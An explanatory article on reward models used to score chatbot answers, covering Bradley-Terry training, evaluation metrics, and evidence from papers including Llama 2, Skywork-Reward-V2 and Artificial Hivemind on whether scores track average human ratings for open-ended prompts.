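# Reward models as judges of open-ended answers: how well their scores track average human ratings

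## What a reward model is and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score, meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Reward models became common with chatbots, whose developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people like. Nobody can read every answer the model produces during training, so developers collect human judgements on a sample, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a different design but still describes single-number reward models as the standard in RLHF.

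People can also rate answers directly. If several people independently rate the same answer from 1 to 5, the mean of their ratings is its average human rating. Most reward models learn from choices between answers, not from ratings, so their scores aren't designed to estimate that mean.

### From choices to scores

In early work at Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two candidate answers at every turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also recorded how strongly each worker preferred the chosen answer, but they used this only to discard the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,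 had labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. This collects comparisons faster, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Either way, the record is relative. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

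To turn such records into a scorer, developers start from a language model that already handles text well. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer with a single output. The network reads the prompt and the answer together, and the output at the last word is the score, r. Training then adjusts the network so that its scores fit the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

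P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives about 0.73. The model's forecast is that 73 people in 100 would choose A. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

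loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they chose B. The correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large when they chose B. Over many people judging the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the probability of A implied by the gap between the scores equals the share of people who choose A.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same choices as well as 1.2 and 0.2, so in pairwise training any constant can be added to all the scores for a prompt without changing the fit. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

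The gap therefore reflects how many people would choose A over B, which can differ from how much better they find it. If 95 people in 100 slightly prefer A to B, the fitted Bradley-Terry gap is 2.9. If 73 in 100 prefer C to D and many of them think D is dreadful, the fitted gap is 1.0, although the average ratings of C and D are much further apart than those of A and B.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices, which helps explain why scores might follow average ratings. It assumes that every answer has one fixed value, and that each rater perceives this value plus a private bias for each answer, then picks the answer that seems higher. The difference between a rater's two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on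 zero. If all of this holds, the score recovers what raters have in common once their private tastes cancel out, which is close to the idea of an average rating.

Lambert's lecture on preference data, *Lecture 8*, lists ways in which real preferences violate the assumptions behind the score: they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. The data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in exactly one comparison. That is too few to estimate the answer's score directly, so the network has to predict it from features the answer shares with others.

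### Kinds of scorer

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, but some use ratings. The network still outputs one number (or one for each quality, such as correctness and verbosity), and the loss is the squared difference between that output and the rating a person gave. This loss leaves no arbitrary constant in the scores, so a score of 3.5 predicts a rating of 3.5.

For a long time nobody could compare the two methods fairly, because the public datasets contained either pairs or ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same answers and trained both kinds of model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The results differed only slightly on RewardBench, which tests how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The rating-trained model reached 93.0%. The best pair-trained model, whose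 loss gave more weight to stronger preferences, reached 92.7%, and plain Bradley-Terry training reached 91.5%. Training on ratings first and then on pairs gave 93.7%. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so choosing between two answers can reveal a difference that ratings on a coarse five-point scale miss.

Both methods are still in use. The main comparison in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses six open reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings.

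The remaining kind of scorer gives its judgement as text. An LLM judge is a general language model with no scoring head, prompted to rate an answer or compare two. A generative reward model is trained for the task and writes a judgement, often with reasoning. Anyone who needs a number must extract it from the model's output. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two Claude models for a rating ten times and took the mean. Another common method is to show the model the answer next to a reference answer and use the probability it assigns to the verdict "A".

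With the second method, the verdict is nearly settled once the model has written out its reasoning, so the probability tends to end up close to 0 or 1. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional and a generative reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same small language model. The generative one was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards in training. Direct ratings from a judge can also be uninformative. In *QUEST* (2026), a paper on a research agent, a judge marked open-ended reports against a list of criteria, and about half got full marks or close to it. When each report was instead compared with one from a stronger model, nearly every report lost, so neither approach could separate decent reports from poor ones.

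Some designs combine these types. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that learns from pairs but outputs a probability for each step of a fixed rating scale. The paper argues that ordinary pairwise scores have no bounds and no fixed meaning, so nobody can set a threshold above which an answer counts as good.

### Yardsticks

The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. When human ratings are available, researchers can also compute one of three commonly used correlations, each of which ranges from −1 to 1.

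- Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when scores are plotted against ratings. With s for scores, h for ratings and bars for means, it is Σ(s − s̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)²). Stretching or shifting either scale leaves it unchanged. *Machine individuality* (2026) makes use of this in comparing model ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1.
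- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it ignores spacing and looks only at order.
- Kendall correlation counts the pairs that scores and ratings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Without ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

These can disagree wildly. Take five invented answers to one prompt, four of them good and one bad, and two invented reward models.

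| Answer | Average human rating | Score, model X | Score, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −2.4 | −1 |

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 40% | 100% |

Model X ranks the four good answers in the reverse of the human order. Its Pearson correlation is still nearly perfect, because the bad answer is so far from the rest that it almost entirely determines the result. Model Y ranks all the answers correctly but scores answer 1 far above answer 2, even though people see almost no difference between them.

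### What people use the scores for

Which of the two models is better depends on the job. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only which answer ranks first matters. The system keeps answer 1 with model Y and answer 4 with model X. Answer 4 is rated only 0.3 points lower, even though model X has an accuracy of 40%.

Training uses the scores differently. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the chatbot produces a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive reward makes similar answers more likely in future. With model Y, answer 1 would get 1.9 and answer 2 exactly 0, so training would strongly favour answer 1 and do nothing to encourage answer 2, which people like almost as much. Model X looks safer for training despite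 its worse accuracy, because it would give all four good answers between 0.4 and 0.6 and the bad one −2.0.

Developers also use reward models to filter data. They score a large collection of answers and keep the top 30%, for example, for further training. Because the answers respond to many different prompts, the filter compares scores between prompts as well as within them. Scores can also replace human ratings when a developer wants to know which of two chatbots gives better answers and has no time to ask people. LLM judges do much of this evaluation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench, still mainly measures accuracy, but it has the reward model pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

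### Why open-ended prompts are the hard case

We can check a scorer's verdict on a sum or a factual question against the right answer. An open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers, so the only standard is how people react to them. Such prompts are a large part of what people ask. In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 data, 45.6% of prompts asked for generated text and another 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted short English requests from real chatbot users and found 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 with a single valid answer. Creative writing was the largest category, at 58% of the open-ended requests.

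A chatbot can produce dozens of decent replies to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Different people will like different ones, yet the average ratings may be almost equal. To measure such averages with some precision, Jiang and colleagues took 50 prompts, including this one, with 15 answers each, and collected 25 ratings per answer, 18,750 in all. They argue that a reward model should give similar scores to answers with similar average ratings, and that training a chatbot on widely spread scores will make it overvalue one of those answers.

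Pairwise training data are poorly suited to teaching a reward model to recognize when two answers are about equally good. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could not rate two good answers as equal, and its developers then discarded the 22% of pairs for which the annotators' preferences averaged about zero. Bai and colleagues also dropped the weakest preferences. Both decisions make sense for getting clean labels, but they remove the near-ties that are common with open-ended prompts, so a model trained on the remaining pairs has seen few examples of them.

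Malik and colleagues test a simple version of the problem with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model must score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the correct colours. Metaphors about time have no fixed list of correct answers, and people disagree about how to read their scores. One view is that a good reward model's score can stand in for the average human rating. Another is that the score separates good answers from bad ones but does little to show which of several good answers people rate higher. A third is that the average rating is the wrong target, because it erases real differences between raters.

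## The view that the score can stand in for the average rater

One person's opinion is a poor guide to what people in general think of an answer. Suppose 75 people in 100 prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random will agree with each other 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 75% of the time. So a model can predict people better than they predict one another, even without better taste, as long as it has learned from so many judgements that individual quirks cancel out.

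If one person's rating typically differs from an answer's average rating by 1 point, the mean of four people's ratings will typically differ from it by about 0.5. A reward model's score that is also off by 0.5, once converted to the rating scale, is about as accurate as the mean of four raters and costs almost nothing. People who hold this view compare the score with what a developer would otherwise have, which is often one person's judgement or none at all.

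### Reward models against one more person

The early evidence comes from a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest, but two labellers still agreed on only 72% of the training comparisons. Combining three labellers' votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as we would expect if individual errors cancel out. To cover as many comparisons as possible, though, the team usually collected only one label for each.

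Stiennon and colleagues then measured how often their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with single labellers and with the combined vote of at least three. Both summaries in a pair came from the same system, so the reward model couldn't do well just by recognising the better system's work. The figures are percentages, with standard errors for the comparisons with groups.

| Source of the summaries | Labeller with labeller | Reward model with labeller | Labeller with group | Reward model with group |
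|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller system | 68.6 | 70.8 | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 72.5 ± 3.8 |
| Reddit, larger system | 70.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 ± 2.9 | 77.8 ± 10.0 |
| Reddit, larger system trained to raise its score | 60.4 | 62.3 | 66.0 ± 7.6 | 75.0 ± 9.8 |
| News articles | 66.9 | 66.5 | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 80.0 ± 6.1 |

The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did, even on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. The group columns test the view more directly, because a group's vote is closer to the average rater than one person's choice is. In three of the four rows, the reward model matched the group more often than a single labeller did, but the standard errors make these differences less certain than they look. In the third row, always picking the longer summary would have matched the group 80% of the time, more often than the reward model did.

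A group of three labellers also predicted individual labellers better than the reward model did, by 3 to 8 points in every row. So this early model was about as good as one additional labeller, but not as good as three together.

Model errors can also be harder to average out than human ones. Raters' quirks vary from person to person, so they fade as we average over more people. A reward model can make the same mistake on every answer of a certain type, and averaging over more answers won't remove it. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, the reward model scored the edited version higher almost as often as people preferred it (82.8% against 84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, and the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If a developer used this model to compare a concise system with a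 wordy one, scoring more summaries would make the result look more certain without correcting the bias against shorter summaries.

For the view to hold, the gap between two scores must also predict how often people choose the higher-scored answer, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2022 by comparing the model's forecasts with people's choices at each size of gap. If the forecasts are calibrated, people choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time when the forecast is 73%. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the favoured answer a little more often than forecast.

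This result supports reading the gap between two answers' scores as an estimate of how many people would prefer one answer to the other. It is weaker evidence of how well a model can tell answers apart, because a model that forecast 60% for every pair and was right 60% of the time would also be perfectly calibrated.

### Llama 2's test with ratings

Those comparisons all concern choices between two answers. Meta compared reward model scores with human ratings when it developed Llama 2, a family of openly released language models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons.

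The team trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. For example, instructions for building a bomb might help the person who asked for them but aren't safe. A single model would have to both pick the better answer and recognise prompts designed to elicit something harmful, which the team thought might confuse it. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the safety model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

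When Meta trained the chatbot, it used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. So each score was meant to reflect people's opinion of either an answer's safety or its helpfulness, rather than their overall opinion of the answer.

Touvron and colleagues also changed the training loss, subtracting a margin from the gap between the two scores before applying the sigmoid. The margin is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference, so the model needs a wider gap to get the same loss. The loss therefore takes into account how strong people's preferences are, which the plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores, and this should bring scores closer to ratings. But the margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made this worse.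 The team suggested future work on calibrating the scores.

To find out whether the scores could judge single answers, Touvron and colleagues collected one set of test prompts for helpfulness and another for safety. Three annotators rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. For each reward model, the team plotted the average score against the rating, with a shaded band showing one standard deviation either side. They concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences. They argued that a score can therefore be used as a "point-wise metric", a measure of a single answer, even though the models had learned from pairs of answers. Calibration has a looser meaning here than in Bai and colleagues' work. Average scores rise with ratings, but no one has checked predicted probabilities against observed frequencies.

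Average scores can rise smoothly with human ratings even when the scores of single answers vary widely. Suppose a reward model's average score rises by exactly 0.5 with each step of a seven-point rating scale, and the scores of answers with the same rating follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. On a graph, the average scores would form a straight line. Yet an answer rated 6 would score higher than an answer rated 5 only 59% of the time, and an answer rated 7 would score lower than an answer rated 1 in 8% of cases. If all seven ratings were equally common, the correlation between scores and ratings across single answers would be 0.55.

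The shaded bands in Meta's graphs show how much scores vary around the average for each rating. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the answers with a given rating fall outside the band. Unlike an error bar on an average, the band doesn't shrink as researchers add more answers. To judge how far we can trust one score, we have to compare the width of the band with the rise in the line. If the line rises by one standard deviation per step, the higher-rated of two answers one step apart gets the higher score 76% of the time. If it rises by a third of a standard deviation, this falls to 59%, as in the invented example.

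The helpfulness model's results on pairs suggest the scatter was considerable. It was right 80.7% of the time when annotators found one answer significantly better, but 60.9% when they found it slightly better and 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Some of the drop in accuracy comes from the raters, who also disagree more about similar answers. When three people compared Llama 2's answers with another chatbot's on a 7-point scale, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

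Meta mostly used the scores to compare averages over many answers, which is the use the graphs best support. The team picked promising versions of the chatbot by their scores, which was cheaper and faster than asking people, and then had people evaluate the major versions. It also checked the scores against a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that they were drifting away from human preferences.

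Averaging didn't make the scores neutral, though. When Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2's chatbot with ChatGPT, their reward models gave Llama 2 a bigger lead than GPT-4 did as a judge. They had expected this, and used GPT-4 for the final comparison because their reward models might be biased towards Llama 2.

### Weak models and strong ones

Meta could train reward models on a million comparisons of its own, but many researchers used a public reward model, often without checking how good it was. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested ten public models on Anthropic's preference data, after using GPT-4 to correct labels and remove unusable pairs. On the mixed test set, accuracy ranged from 46.3%, worse than guessing, to 80.2% for Starling-34B. GPT-J, another commonly used reward model, got 66.5% on this set but only 45.3% on pairs about harmlessness.

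They then compared scores from GPT-J and Starling-34B with human ratings. A small chatbot wrote the answers, and three postgraduates rated them using shared criteria that included harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy and fluency. The raters had to review all their ratings at the end to keep their standards consistent. GPT-J's scores tracked the average ratings poorly, while Starling-34B's tracked them reasonably well. The researchers advised against using GPT-J as an evaluator and used Starling-34B for the rest of their experiments.

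This comparison relies on averages too. To make the graphs easier to read, the researchers divided each test set into five parts, or shards, and averaged the scores within each one. With only five points, a correlation above 0.5 would appear about one time in five even if scores and ratings were unrelated. Combining several test sets gives more points, but then a model can appear to track people just by scoring answers to one kind of prompt higher than another, as the raters did, even if it can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart.

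The difference between the two models is still believable, because Starling-34B, which tracked ratings better, was also much more accurate on pairs than GPT-J. If the difference is real, the score can stand in for the average rater with Starling-34B but not with GPT-J, so a developer has to test each reward model against people before using it in their place.

### What better data added

Newer reward models now provide better evidence for the view than the public models of 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI noticed in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that open reward models kept improving on RewardBench without consistently improving elsewhere. Of the top 20 models on that benchmark, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. The team suspected that poor data was limiting the models, so it kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving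 the training pairs.

It gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and filtered them in two stages. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small share of the pairs. They had a written guideline for each pair and could verify facts with search engines and chatbots, but they made the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and searched the collection for more pairs like those it got wrong. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team ran this loop eight times.

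The second stage was fully automated. Reward models from the first stage sorted through the tens of millions of remaining pairs, and language models decided doubtful cases. This left 26 million pairs for training. Fewer than 20 people did all the human checking, over about nine months.

Human checking accounted for most of the improvement. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the training data brought almost no improvement. In an experiment on one round of the first stage, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark result by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how well the annotators were equipped. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those with the guidelines and tools added 3.2.

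The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Several of these benchmarks test correctness or use labels made by other models, but the new model also predicted people's choices better. It matched 77.3% of real users' choices in the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, against 64.2% for the older model. On the team's own held-out human judgements it reached 81.2%, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. An experimental version averaged 88.6% on the seven benchmarks after the team added the pairs it had discarded to the training data, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

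Liu and colleagues also came close to testing the view's central claim. They relabelled human-checked pairs using different methods and counted how often each method reproduced the original label. On subjective pairs, people working without language models reproduced it 76% of the time, and language models alone 63%. Language models guided by human judgements on similar pairs did so 84% of the time, more often than the unaided people.

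However, that label reflects how annotators applied a guideline, not an average of many people's tastes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a guideline makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. More consistent labels are easier to predict, which could explain part of the high agreement. This objection applies less to the 77.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations, because those users could choose whichever answer they liked.

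The data also contain few of the difficult comparisons that open-ended prompts produce. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the collection, while creative writing makes up 4.1% and brainstorming 0.16%. The annotators focused on objective pairs that were unlikely to cause disagreement, and the team discarded any pair for which they couldn't tell which answer was better.

The benchmark results show how often a model picks the right answer, but not whether the size of its score matches an average rating. The test with prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow" comes closest to measuring that, because it also checks that equally good answers get similar scores. The new 8-billion-parameter model got 81.2% on this test, while a 70-billion-parameter model got 88.3%, even though the smaller model beats it comfortably on the benchmark as a whole.

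## The view that the score separates good from bad answers but not good from good

A reward model can do well on many benchmarks by giving faulty answers lower scores, because a typical test pair has one sound answer and one that is wrong, unsafe or beside the point. This doesn't help it choose between two good metaphors about time. People who hold this view accept that scores follow ratings when answers vary a lot in quality, but they attribute most of that match to the bad answers. Among answers that people like about equally, they expect the score to reveal little.

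Developers often discard near-ties from the training data, which is a reason to expect reward models to have trouble telling good answers apart. Jiang and colleagues, who provide the main evidence for this view, predicted for this reason that reward models would do worse on answers of similar quality.

### Ratings for 750 answers

They became interested in the question because chatbots' answers are so alike. When they had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Reward models could add to this similarity by leading chatbots to favor one of several equally good answers.

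To get varied answers for people to rate, the team pooled many models' answers to each of 50 prompts, sorted them into 15 clusters by similarity and took one answer from each cluster. Crowdworkers whose first language was English, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it achieved the user's goal. The team also made 10 pairs of answers per prompt and asked 25 people to compare each pair, which added 12,500 judgements. People could say that one answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were similar. In all, 2,296 people took part.

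Jiang and colleagues compared scorers with the average human rating because they wanted to measure shared judgement. One person may prefer the river metaphor and another the weaver metaphor, but if both average 4.0, people as a group value them equally. However, the rating instructions skew the average because they describe a good answer as relevant, accurate and useful, which suits a product description better than a joke.

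The team tested three kinds of scorer. Six were reward models from the top of RewardBench. Another four were LLM judges. These were GPT-4o and Prometheus, a small open model trained for grading, each prompted once to rate overall quality and once to rate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The remaining 56 were ordinary language models that gave no verdict at all. For these, the team measured how predictable the model found each answer, using a quantity called perplexity:

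perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | everything before it))

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and if the probability is 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The team treated low perplexity as a high score. Perplexity makes a good baseline because it isn't designed to measure quality. It still reflects quality to some extent, since nearly all 56 models were chat models, which developers had already trained towards answers people like.

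### Leaving out the best and worst answers

To find answers of similar quality, the team removed those with unusually high or low average ratings, using a rule called Tukey's fences. Put the 750 average ratings in order, and let Q1 and Q3 be the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up. The rule keeps ratings between these two limits:

Q1 − k × (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + k × (Q3 − Q1)

A smaller k excludes more answers. If Q1 were 3.4 and Q3 were 4.0, a k of 3.0 would keep every answer rated 1.6 or higher, because the upper limit of 5.8 is off the scale. A k of 0.5 would keep only answers rated between 3.1 and 4.3. Jiang and colleagues lowered k from 3.0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.5, and even the strictest setting removed only the most extreme fifth of the answers, keeping 598 of 750. "Similar quality" is therefore a loose description of the remaining answers, because many of them still differ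 noticeably.

For pairs, the researchers ranked all 500 by how many people had called the two answers similar, then formed subsets ranging from the most similar 95% to the most similar 60%. They then correlated the difference between the two answers' scores with the strength of people's preference. The table gives the results for the full sets and the strictest subsets.

| Scorer | All 750 answers | 598 answers of similar quality | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
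|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM, 27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o as judge, three criteria | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
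| Perplexity, 56 language models | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.33 |

Jiang and colleagues call these correlations Pearson in their main text but Spearman in their figure and table captions. The difference matters because removing a few very bad answers can lower a Pearson correlation sharply but usually affects a Spearman correlation less.

Every scorer in the table did worse on the similar answers, as the view predicts, though some of the drop may be a statistical effect of including only similar answers. The drop is easier to judge as a share of correct choices. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.46 means the better-rated of two random answers gets the higher score about 65% of the time. At 0.35, this falls to 61%. For the older Skywork model, the share falls from 60% to 57%.

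The reward models' scores tracked average human ratings weakly on both the full set and the subset. Under this view, we would expect close tracking on the full set and poor tracking only on the subset. One possible explanation is that the full set also contained few bad answers. Chatbots wrote all of the answers, mostly in response to simple requests, so even the full set may have mostly tested how well the models could distinguish among good answers.

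Perplexity, which measures how predictable an answer is to a language model, tracked average ratings about as well as a typical reward model's score did. On the full set of answers, the correlation with ratings averaged 0.36 for perplexity across the 56 language models and 0.33 for scores across the six reward models.

### Similar answers to the same prompt

The main test mixes answers to all 50 prompts, but a developer who uses best-of-n selection needs to compare answers to one prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried several other ways of choosing similar answers, some of which chose within each prompt. When they picked the most similar 40% of answers from the whole pool, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the method. When they picked the most similar 40% within each prompt, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. For reward models, these results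 don't really support their conclusion that the finding holds whichever method they use.

This might mean that reward models can tell similar answers to the same prompt apart after all. But choosing answers within each prompt leaves the differences between prompts in place, and if the correlation is still computed across all prompts, those differences alone could keep it from falling.

The pairs avoid this problem, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Of the six reward models, all but the Tulu 3 model had a lower correlation with people's preferences than any of the 56 language models' perplexities, even though most reward models learn from this kind of comparison. On the 300 most similar pairs, the two Skywork models and QRM had correlations close to zero. GPT-4o's correlation fell less, from an already low 0.24 to 0.18.

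These results don't prove the original worry that reward models give very different scores to equally good answers, because a correlation doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread. If 15 answers had the same average rating, an ideal reward model would give them all the same score, and the correlation would be undefined. The test measures how well scores follow the small remaining differences in rating. To find out whether the scores are too far apart, the team would have had to compare the spread of the scores with the spread of the ratings.

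### Answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also expected scorers to do worse on answers that people disagree about. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of raters who gave each of the five ratings. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all 25 raters give the same rating and 2.32 if five raters choose each rating. They then kept only the answers with the highest entropy, from the top 16% (120 answers) down to the top 2% (15 answers).

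On the 120 most disputed answers, the Tulu 3 model's correlation was 0.32, down from 0.46, and GPT-4o's was 0.37, down from 0.43. On the top 30, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.16. The figures for the smallest subsets mean little, because two unrelated sets of 30 numbers often have a correlation of 0.2 or more, positive or negative.

The result also depends on how we define disagreement. We can instead measure it by the share of raters who didn't choose the most common rating. On the 120 answers with the most disagreement by this measure, the reward models' average correlation was 0.36, slightly higher than on the full set, and on the top 30 it was 0.38. These data therefore don't firmly establish that disagreement among raters makes single answers harder to score.

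For pairs, the subsets are larger and the drop is clearer. On the 325 most disputed pairs, the Tulu 3 model's correlation was 0.17, down from 0.40, and GPT-4o's was 0.03, down from 0.24. But this is close to being the earlier test again. The team defined disagreement about a pair as

1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the "similar" votes) / all votes

The measure is 0.5, its highest possible value, if the votes split evenly between the two answers or if all 25 people agree that the answers are similar. A high value therefore means that a pair has no clear winner, whether or not people disagree about it.

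### Creative writing with the mistakes removed

Another way to test the view is to remove faulty answers and keep pairs in which people still see a clear difference. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. The texts cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to product reviews and speeches.

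Two creative writing instructors outlined the tasks, a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors checked the results. Twenty language models each wrote five texts per prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. The team kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, their scores differed by at least one point, and they had no obvious confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

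Four reward models that output only a score picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, little better than guessing. Averages for each model and language ranged from 46.8% to 62.6%.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B (score only) | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (score only) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (score only) | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B (score only) | 46.8% | 51.2% |
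| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The average of 52.7% should be read with caution. AceMath-7B and the larger Skywork model have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight groups of genres, which is probably a copying error. Without those two results, the average is 54.7%. AceMath was also built to judge mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance, so score-only models can capture some of the annotators' preferences.

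Still, the result is good evidence for the view, and in one respect stronger than the correlations, because the texts in these pairs weren't close in quality. In English, annotators gave the better texts an average score of 2.9 and the worse ones 1.6, a difference the reward models mostly missed. Length doesn't explain why they missed it. The team describes the pairs as matched for length, but the better English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, with closer medians of about 960 and 790, so a model that simply preferred longer texts would probably have beaten 50%.

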